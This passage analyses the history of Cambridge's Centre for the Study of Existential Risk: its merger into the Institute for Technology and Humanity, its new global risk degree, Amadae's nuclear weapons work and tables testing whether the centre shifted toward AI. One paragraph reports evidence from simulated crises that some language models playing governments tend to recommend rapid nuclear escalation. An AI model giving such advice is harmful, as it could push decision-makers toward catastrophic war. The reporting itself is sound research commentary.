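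CSER's *Institute for Technology and Humanity launches in Cambridge* (2023) places more emphasis on combining knowledge from different disciplines, technologies and sectors. It describes CSER as one of the founding centres and highlights volcanoes, COVID-19 and Connelly's four horsemen. The day after the launch, the British government announced £10 million for research on extreme risks. CSER welcomed the funding, although it was not a grant to the centre.

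Press coverage focused mostly on AI. BBC News' *Cambridge University launches Institute for Technology and Humanity* reported a new centre "for artificial intelligence (AI) and technology". This focus was understandable, because two of the institute's three centres study AI almost exclusively. The institute's planned research included lessons from COVID-19, the misuse of generative AI and the development of AI that responds to emotions.

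CSER kept its name, director, advisory board and subject when it joined the Institute for Technology and Humanity. The institute's three centres were to continue "work in their respective areas", but with a structure that made it easier to work together. The university's article gave Cambridge research on volcanoes and global communications as an example of the institute's work, so natural hazards were evidently still within its scope despite the focus on technology in its name.

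CSER mainly gave up administrative independence, which it had never had much of because it was first hosted by CRASSH. The 2024 advertisement for its director went out under the institute's name (University of Cambridge's *Director (Fixed term)* (2024)). By January 2025 CSER's co-ordinator was also the institute's deputy manager. The institute's manager reports to an official of the School of Arts and Humanities, the part of the university that includes ITH. A request for a permanent post now needs approval from more people, who also have to consider the needs of two other centres.

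Membership also has benefits. A centre with 18 full-time staff can't easily run its own admissions office or replace an administrator who falls ill, and a university would find it harder to close a larger institute when one grant ends. By 2026 the Institute for Technology and Humanity's *People* page listed 53 people. Cave had become a co-director of the institute and was also CFI's academic director. Amadae led CSER, Rachel Adams was CFI's executive director, and Ramit Debnath was executive director of the Centre for Human-Inspired AI.

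ITH seems unlikely to have changed what CSER's researchers studied. It is more likely to have an effect through appointments and teaching, because the centres now share those decisions with the institute.

### A degree in global risk

Teaching gave CSER a way to argue for lasting posts that did not depend on finding another donor like Jaan Tallinn. Grants end on a fixed date, however good the research has been, but a degree brings in fees every year as long as enough people apply, and the university has to provide staff to teach the students it admits.

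The University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk) x 2* called the MPhil in Global Risk and Resilience, a master's degree, the world's first full-time postgraduate course in existential risk studies. The two new assistant professors would design and lead the course, supervise students and continue their own research. CSER wanted people with complementary skills, such as assessing risks, modelling complex systems or making policy. The likely specialities were transformative technology, the breakdown of global systems, and international security.

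These posts were nevertheless less secure than one would expect from the argument for teaching, because the university initially had money for only four years. CFI, which already ran two master's degrees, could advertise a permanent post within months. In December 2025 the university advertised another fixed-term assistant professorship at CSER, to start by 1 September 2026 (University of Cambridge's *Assistant Professor in Global Risk and Resilience (Fixed Term)* (2025)).

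CSER planned for the first students to start in October 2025, but it is uncertain whether they started then or later. Preparations were well advanced, with a postgraduate co-ordinator in place by January 2025 and Marcoci an assistant professor at CSER by that October.

The degree has two core modules, one on the fundamentals of global risk and resilience and one on its frontiers. Students get at least 48 hours of seminars and ten hours of individual supervision (two for each of two essays and six for a dissertation). For a class of fifteen, supervision would take 150 hours a year, not counting seminar preparation or marking. Much of that time comes from people who would otherwise be doing research. The University of Cambridge has also added a doctorate in the subject. Doctoral students present their work at CSER's weekly seminar or its conference.

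Teaching may also affect the choice of subjects. A donor can fund research on one danger, but a course on the fundamentals has to cover several and explain how they are related, which requires teachers with different specialities. Marcoci works on AI and democratic institutions. Charlotte Hammer works on health security, which was not among the three specialities suggested in the advertisement, so the choice of candidates seems to have mattered at least as much as the plan.

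The word "resilience" in the degree's title may partly reflect a change in ideas. The centre's founders wrote about extreme technology, while "resilience" is a term used by researchers who study vulnerable societies. The choice may also have been practical. Governments, banks and insurers use the word too, so it probably looks better on a job application than "existential risk".

### Amadae and nuclear weapons

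S. M. Amadae came to the centre from the University of Helsinki in March 2025. The centre had already listed her as a research affiliate, and she had written with Shahar Avin about machine learning and nuclear weapons for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Sonja Amadae* lists her main subjects as nuclear war, collective action on climate change, and AI's effect on people's ability to govern catastrophic risks.

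In the last of these, Amadae studies what happens to public decisions as people conduct more of their communication and social life through digital systems, whereas most AI safety research is about what a powerful system might do. She calls this "computational tyranny" and is writing a book about it. In the risk formula, AI would then be a vulnerability as well as a hazard, because a society that can no longer argue sensibly would cope worse with a pandemic or a war.

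Her first appointments closely matched her interests. In the summer of 2025 CSER sought a research assistant to work with her three days a week on nuclear war and security, and on how AI affects the governance of catastrophic risk. The post was initially for one year.

Nuclear war had always been on CSER's list of dangers, but the centre had done less work on it than its importance might suggest. The founders used nuclear weapons mainly as a comparison for newer technologies. Later researchers studied particular aspects, such as arms races, famine after a nuclear war, and the risk of escalation in Ukraine. Paul Ingram, a disarmament specialist who had managed academic programmes at CSER, had left the full-time staff by January 2025. Connelly had said in 2023 that nuclear war was closer than at any time since the Cold War, but his own project was a book on several kinds of catastrophe.

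In May 2026 CSER and the University of Helsinki launched a free textbook, *Nuclear Weapons, Planetary Risks, and Human Consequences*, and an online course based on it. Both cover alliances, possible cyber-attacks on warhead facilities, and the public's role in decisions about nuclear weapons. In the University of Cambridge's *Nuclear weapons are back in the headlines*, Amadae said that many of the Cold War's arms-control experts had died and that her generation now had to explain the danger. The subject is especially urgent in Finland, which long opposed nuclear weapons but joined NATO in 2023 after Russia invaded Ukraine.

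Amadae believes that a new arms race is beginning. The United States, Russia and China have all been modernising their nuclear weapons and the systems that control them, and several countries without nuclear weapons have begun to debate whether they need them. She criticised Britain in particular for bringing back B61-12 bombs, American nuclear weapons dropped from aircraft, and argued that this might violate the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. NATO governments reply that the bombs remain under American control and that the alliance's sharing arrangements are older than the treaty. Amadae also compared the B61-12's maximum yield of 50 kilotons with ten for the Hiroshima bomb. Most historians put the Hiroshima figure nearer 15, which would still make the B61-12 about three times as powerful.

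Amadae argued that a leader who believes missiles are on their way may have about fifteen minutes to decide what to do, and might simply follow an AI system's advice. She warned that some systems tend to recommend rapid escalation. Much of the evidence for this comes from simulated crises in which language models play governments, so it is a poor guide to the systems that armed forces actually use, most of which are secret. But relying on an AI system under such time pressure would be dangerous even if it had no bias towards escalation, because it could still misread a radar signal.

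Amadae was still director when the course appeared, more than a year after she took up a post first advertised for twelve months. Among the directors since Price, her interests are the most clearly reflected in the centre's output. But world events were also drawing attention to nuclear war, and a textbook costs far less than a team of researchers. To make nuclear war a lasting part of CSER's research, she would need to raise money for people to study it.

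## Did the centre turn toward AI? Staff, money and publications

The university's announcement of CSER in 2012 was mostly about AI. CFI, the centre's best-funded offshoot, studies little else, and Tallinn first became interested in existential risk because of AI. It would be easy to assume that CSER gradually became an AI centre too. Three readings of its history compete:

- CSER stayed broad, and AI remained one subject among several.
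- Its AI work grew, but mostly at CFI and in the joint programme, AI:FAR.
- AI entered CSER's other subjects, as a possible cause of biological, nuclear or political disasters.

All of them could be partly true. The first two differ mainly over whose work belongs to CSER, so which one a count of staff, papers or money supports will depend on how these are divided between the two centres.

### Four headings, then seven

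In early 2020 CSER listed four research areas: biological risks, the environment, AI, and the management of extreme technological risks in general. Its home page listed the same four in January 2022. Three years later the menu on its website had seven headings, still with one for AI. The new headings were systemic risk, global justice, and A Science of Global Risk, a programme funded by the second Templeton grant.

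The longer list slightly exaggerates the change. Two of its entries, A Science of Global Risk and Managing Extreme Technological Risks, were programmes whose Templeton grants had ended, which leaves five current subjects. Elsewhere on the same site, CSER still described its research in terms of the original four.

The centre was still known for its breadth in 2026. Feder (2026), in *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats*, counted it among a handful of centres that work on several existential risks, whereas most groups choose one, such as climate change or nuclear war. Amadae defended this breadth to Feder by arguing, much as Avin and colleagues had in 2018, that one set of preparations may help with several dangers. The master's degree started in 2025. Its first class of about 30 students came from 14 countries and from subjects including mathematics, philosophy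 and medicine.

A heading on a website doesn't show how much staff time a research stream has, however. One stream might have five people and another half of one person's time, so staffing is a better guide.

### Counting researchers

The simplest method is to assign each researcher to one subject, based on their main project at the time rather than their degree. Work on food and volcanoes counts as environment. Work on ethics, law, politics, forecasting and nuclear war counts as cross-cutting questions. The count excludes directors, administrators, visitors and affiliates, but includes Haydn Belfield because he published research while working as a project manager.

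The *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk Update* names eight researchers, apart from Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had started by the summer of 2016 or were about to. Yang Liu, who studied decision theory for advanced AI, was the only one of the eight working on AI. Rhodes worked on biotechnology and Amano on environmental catastrophe. The other five worked on questions that apply to many dangers: Avin on classifying catastrophes, Wintle on horizon scanning, Weitzdörfer on law, Beard on future generations, and Currie on the culture of science.

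| Group | Total | AI | Biology | Environment | Cross-cutting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers, summer 2016 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Recruits, late 2018 to early 2020 | 9 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Researchers, January 2025 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| New posts, 2025–2026 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The second and fourth rows count new people or posts, not everyone at the centre, so the table is not a continuous series. It still shows no sign that AI came to dominate the centre, since by this method AI accounts for less than a quarter of each group.

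Of the people CSER recruited from 2018 to 2020, only Whittlestone and Burden worked mainly on AI. In late 2018 the centre announced Kemp, who was to work on foresight, Tzachor, who studied food security, and Lauren Holt, a zoologist. Holt joined Sundaram on a Schmidt Sciences-funded project about extreme risks from chronic disease. Quigley and Whittlestone followed in spring 2019. The early 2020 report listed four more recruits: Mani, Rios Rojas, Burden and the engineer Catherine Richards, who was to assist Rees.

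Whittlestone and Burden both had close ties to CFI. Whittlestone was a researcher there, and in 2019 CSER described her project as a collaboration between the two centres. Burden joined a project that Ó hÉigeartaigh ran with CFI's Hernández-Orallo. None of the other seven researchers CSER recruited worked mainly on AI.

The joint staff have the opposite effect on the January 2025 figures. CSER then had ten researchers whose subjects are known, and two of them, Avin and Belfield, worked mainly on AI. CSER listed Ó hÉigeartaigh and Burden as alumni, although both were still doing AI research in Cambridge. If they are included, four of the twelve researchers worked mainly on AI.

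| Group | AI share without joint staff | AI share with joint staff |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers, summer 2016 | 1 of 8 (13%) | 1 of 8 (13%) |
| Recruits, late 2018 to early 2020 | 0 of 7 (0%) | 2 of 9 (22%) |
| Researchers, January 2025 | 2 of 10 (20%) | 4 of 12 (33%) |

The AI share rises at each date when the joint staff are included, but shows no clear trend when they are excluded. The groups are so small that one appointment can move a figure by ten percentage points, but the difference is what one would expect if the second reading were right. The growth in AI research happened largely where CSER and CFI overlapped.

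Counting researchers at CFI as well would make CSER and its surroundings look like an AI centre almost from the beginning. In 2016 CFI was about to hire five researchers in Cambridge. If they are added to CSER's eight, six of the thirteen would be working on AI.

### People who changed subject

CSER had taken on four researchers mainly for AI by the end of 2020 (Liu, Whittlestone, Burden and Maas), and all four had left its staff by January 2025. The two AI researchers who remained, Avin and Belfield, had joined for other work. Avin joined to classify catastrophes and later helped lead the report on the malicious use of AI. Belfield joined as a project manager and became a specialist in AI policy.

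A centre can therefore turn toward a subject without hiring new people, if its existing staff change what they study. Not every such change was toward AI, since Mani moved from communication to volcanoes. Most of the environmental researchers had also left by then.

The centre's early plans had focused more on AI than its staffing did. In 2016 it listed ten current research priorities, two of them on AI (decision theory and milestones in AI progress). It listed six more for the following year, four of them on AI (technical safety, strategy and policy, autonomous weapons and, "possibly", the overlap between AI and cybersecurity). CSER meant to pursue most of these with partners, including CFI. A reader of that list in 2016 could reasonably have expected the centre to turn toward AI.

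CSER's use of money it could spend freely is more revealing. In early 2020 it was recruiting up to four researchers from any relevant field, with a grant that ran until August 2024. Maas arrived that summer to work on AI, and Whittlestone, who had been on a joint project with CSER since 2019, moved from CFI. The centre also took on one researcher on unnoticed epidemics and another on global justice. If these four filled the open posts, as seems likely, half the posts went to AI. That is more than AI's share of the earlier recruits, but it also means that CSER chose not to spend the whole grant on AI when interest in the subject was growing quickly.

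The centre's affiliates, most of whom are based elsewhere, focus more on AI than its staff do. At least eight of the 26 on the January 2025 list are known mainly for work on AI, including Allan Dafoe, David Krueger and Jaime Sevilla. An affiliation costs much less than a salary, so the list is better evidence of whom CSER knew than of what it chose to fund.

### Papers

CSER's first conference, in 2016, led to a special issue of the journal *Futures* with fifteen papers. None is mainly about AI. Five deal with the environment, including two on geoengineering and one on preventing supervolcanic eruptions. Two deal with biological research or chemical weapons, and the other eight are more general. Most of the authors worked elsewhere, so the collection reflects the people CSER attracted and the papers it accepted. Researchers with a paper on AI also had other places to send it.

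The centre's report of early 2020 describes twelve papers and reports. Three are about AI or closely related to it: one on how openly to publish AI research, one on what "transformative AI" means, and one on how companies use personal data to influence people. Whittlestone worked on all three, so leaving out joint staff would again reduce the AI count to zero.

The other nine are a mixed collection. Besides the bibliography of catastrophe research, they include:

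- a comparison of methods for estimating the probability of existential risks, which found that people in the field still often relied on badly made estimates when better ones existed;
- an argument that humanity would do wrong by unanimously choosing extinction, because this would make the sacrifices of earlier generations less worthwhile;
- a mathematical model of the Roman Empire, in which the best way to prevent decline was to stop debasing the coinage and to shrink the army and territory under Marcus Aurelius;
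- a study of the debts of Japanese households after the 2011 tsunami.

Only one of the twelve, on fossil fuel production, was mainly environmental, and none was mainly about biology.

That summer CSER reported nine peer-reviewed papers, four of them on AI. Across both lists, seven of the 21 items, or a third, were on AI. The share seems to have risen during 2020, though the first list includes both papers and reports and the second only papers.

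The later publications are too scattered for a similar figure. In January 2022 CSER's home page featured a paper on an asteroid defence exercise and a report on nuclear disarmament diplomacy. The centre's best-known papers of that year were about climate and volcanoes. Avin and Belfield contributed to substantial work on AI in 2024. Since then CSER staff have also modelled food trade, analysed notices of disease outbreaks and written a textbook on nuclear weapons. The mix of topics looks much like that of 2020, but these are the better-known publications and the rest may differ.

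### Workshops and advice to governments

AI took up a far larger share of the centre's events than of its papers. The late 2018 report lists five expert workshops or workshop series, all involving AI. Two were about AI itself, one on decision theory and the other on what it means for intelligence to be general. A series with the Singaporean government covered AI along with existential risk and foresight. The other two dealt with AI in connection with nuclear weapons and propaganda.

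The spring 2019 report lists another five meetings, not counting an art exhibition and a book launch. Four involved AI, and the fifth was about ethics for mathematicians. Across the two reports, which cover roughly a year, nine of the ten meetings involved AI, though the propaganda series appears in both.

Avin accounts for much of this, having led or helped to run five of the nine meetings. CSER organised several of them jointly with CFI or other partners, and supported some that others had started. The programme for the following months was more varied, with events on local climate planning and on how to evaluate extreme technological risks.

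The centre's policy work also leaned toward AI. Of ten entries in the spring 2019 report, four were entirely about AI, and another combined talks on autonomous weapons with a meeting on biological weapons. Kemp, Belfield, Ó hÉigeartaigh and Cremer sent advice on AI governance to a United Nations panel on digital cooperation. The panel received over 150 submissions and chose theirs as one of five to feature at an online meeting. Kemp's background was in climate negotiations, and Cremer was then a visiting student at CFI.

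Governments and international bodies were writing their first AI policies in those years and asking for advice. The European Union, for example, invited comments on its draft ethical guidelines, and Belfield and Avin responded. Nobody was drafting a comparable policy on super-eruptions. A centre that wants to influence policy will meet the people writing it, which probably partly explains why AI was more prominent in CSER's meetings than in its papers. A civil servant who met the centre in 2019 could easily have taken it for an AI institute as a result.

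### Money for AI

The grants with known amounts that went to CSER, its staff or its partnership with the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative total about $4.05 million. Most of this is the first Templeton grant and the Future of Life Institute's $1 million. None of it was reserved for AI. As with the staff, the answer changes if grants outside this group are counted.

| Grants included | Known total | Reserved for AI |
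|---|---|---|
| CSER, its staff and its BERI partnership | $4.05 million | 0% |
| The above and AI:FAR's 2024 grant | $4.33 million | 6% |
| The above and the £1 million shared with Oxford | $5.83 million | 31% |
| The above and CFI's £10 million | $20.83 million | 81% |

These figures use an exchange rate of $1.50 to the pound, roughly the rate in 2015. The third row counts the whole £1 million as Cambridge money, although some of it went to Oxford. If half went to Oxford, the AI share would be 20%. The last row also counts all of CFI's grant as Cambridge money, although CFI had partners at three other universities.

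The total omits four grants for which CSER's reports give no amounts: the second Templeton grant, the Schmidt grant for chronic disease research, the grant for researchers from any field, and the grant that paid for Burden's project. Only the last was specifically for AI, so including them would probably lower the AI share in the middle rows by an unknown amount.

CSER could also have spent money on AI despite its 0% share, because the figures measure only what donors required. The Templeton programme covered extreme technological risks as a class, including AI, and the centre can spend general gifts on any subject it chooses. Donors often required work on AI at CFI and its joint projects, but not elsewhere. This makes it hard to argue that donors forced CSER to change subject, since they could support AI research at CFI and leave CSER to work on other things.

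### A donor's view

Larks, a pseudonymous writer on effective altruism, compared organisations working on AI risk to help donors choose between them. In one comparison, Larks described the work of CSER and GCRI as more mainstream than that of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group whose research rested on an unusual view of how AI would develop. Larks was more impressed with GCRI's productivity than with CSER's because GCRI's budget was about a tenth of CSER's.

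Larks used an openly subjective method, weighing each group's output against the resources it had used. That comparison makes sense for someone who wants to reduce the risk from AI, but it puts a broad centre at a disadvantage. If one researcher in eight works on AI and a donor divides the centre's whole budget by its AI papers, each paper will seem to cost about eight times as much as it did. GCRI is broad too, so breadth can't explain the whole difference between the two. A Cambridge centre also runs public lectures and conferences and trains young researchers, which a small institute can largely do without.

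CSER would have looked better in such comparisons if it had concentrated on AI. Staying broad made it less attractive to some of the donors most interested in existential risk, which counts in favour of the first reading.

### AI as a cause of other dangers

CSER was studying AI as a cause of other disasters well before Amadae became director. In September 2018 Avin led a workshop called "Plutonium, Silicon and Carbon", on how advances in AI might affect the risk of cyber-attacks on nuclear weapons systems. A month later he began a series with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, on how machine learning could change propaganda. In 2018, however, Avin and his outside partners did most of this work.

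By 2025 it had spread to people who were not AI specialists. Staff lists for 2026 are a poor basis for a full count. The Institute for Technology and Humanity's *Academic staff* has nobody from CSER between A and N except Amadae and Avin, although Hammer and Marcoci both have posts there, and the Centre for Science and Policy still includes people who left CSER years ago. The new posts of 2025 and 2026 are easier to compare:

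| Post | Main subject | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Marcoci, assistant professor | AI | Effects on social and democratic institutions |
| Hammer, assistant professor | Health security | None stated |
| Torres-Ruesta, researcher | Epidemics and pandemics | Help with preparation, and possible misuse |
| Research assistant to Amadae | Nuclear war and governing catastrophic risk | Effect on people's ability to govern |
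| Researcher on Evidence Exchange | Use of research by local government | One example of an emerging technology |

AI is the main subject of one in five posts, which supports the idea that CSER stayed broad. But it plays some part in four in five, which makes the centre look preoccupied with AI.

A stricter test is whether the work would still make sense without AI. Marcoci's and Torres-Ruesta's would not. Amadae's assistant could still study nuclear war, but the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant (0.6 FTE)* (2025) lists AI's effect on governing catastrophic risk first among the subjects, so AI is at least half of the job. The Evidence Exchange post would hardly change. According to the University of Cambridge's *Research Assistant/Associate* (2026), until July 2029 the researcher will help local and combined authorities make better use of academic research. AI appears there only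 as an example, alongside resilience and preparedness, and expertise in it is optional. By this test, three of the five posts count as AI posts.

Some of this would have happened at any centre. AI was changing so quickly by 2025 that a group studying pandemics or nuclear weapons could hardly ignore it, and mentioning AI in a grant application may also help to win money. Daniel Holz, who runs the Existential Risk Laboratory in Chicago, told Feder that concern about AI usually means "AI plus something else", such as nuclear command, infrastructure or disinformation. Holz's laboratory is independent of CSER, so his account suggests that the whole field was moving toward AI.

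The third reading best describes the newest work, while the second explains most of the growth in specialist AI research. Neither contradicts the first about the list of dangers. The centre could still have become narrower while keeping all its old subjects, if every project on disease or war had to include AI to get funding, but the disease and food trade studies suggest that this has not happened. In one CSER project, a researcher developed a bond index to help large investors see where their money goes, so that they can choose, for instance, not to finance fossil fuels or AI.
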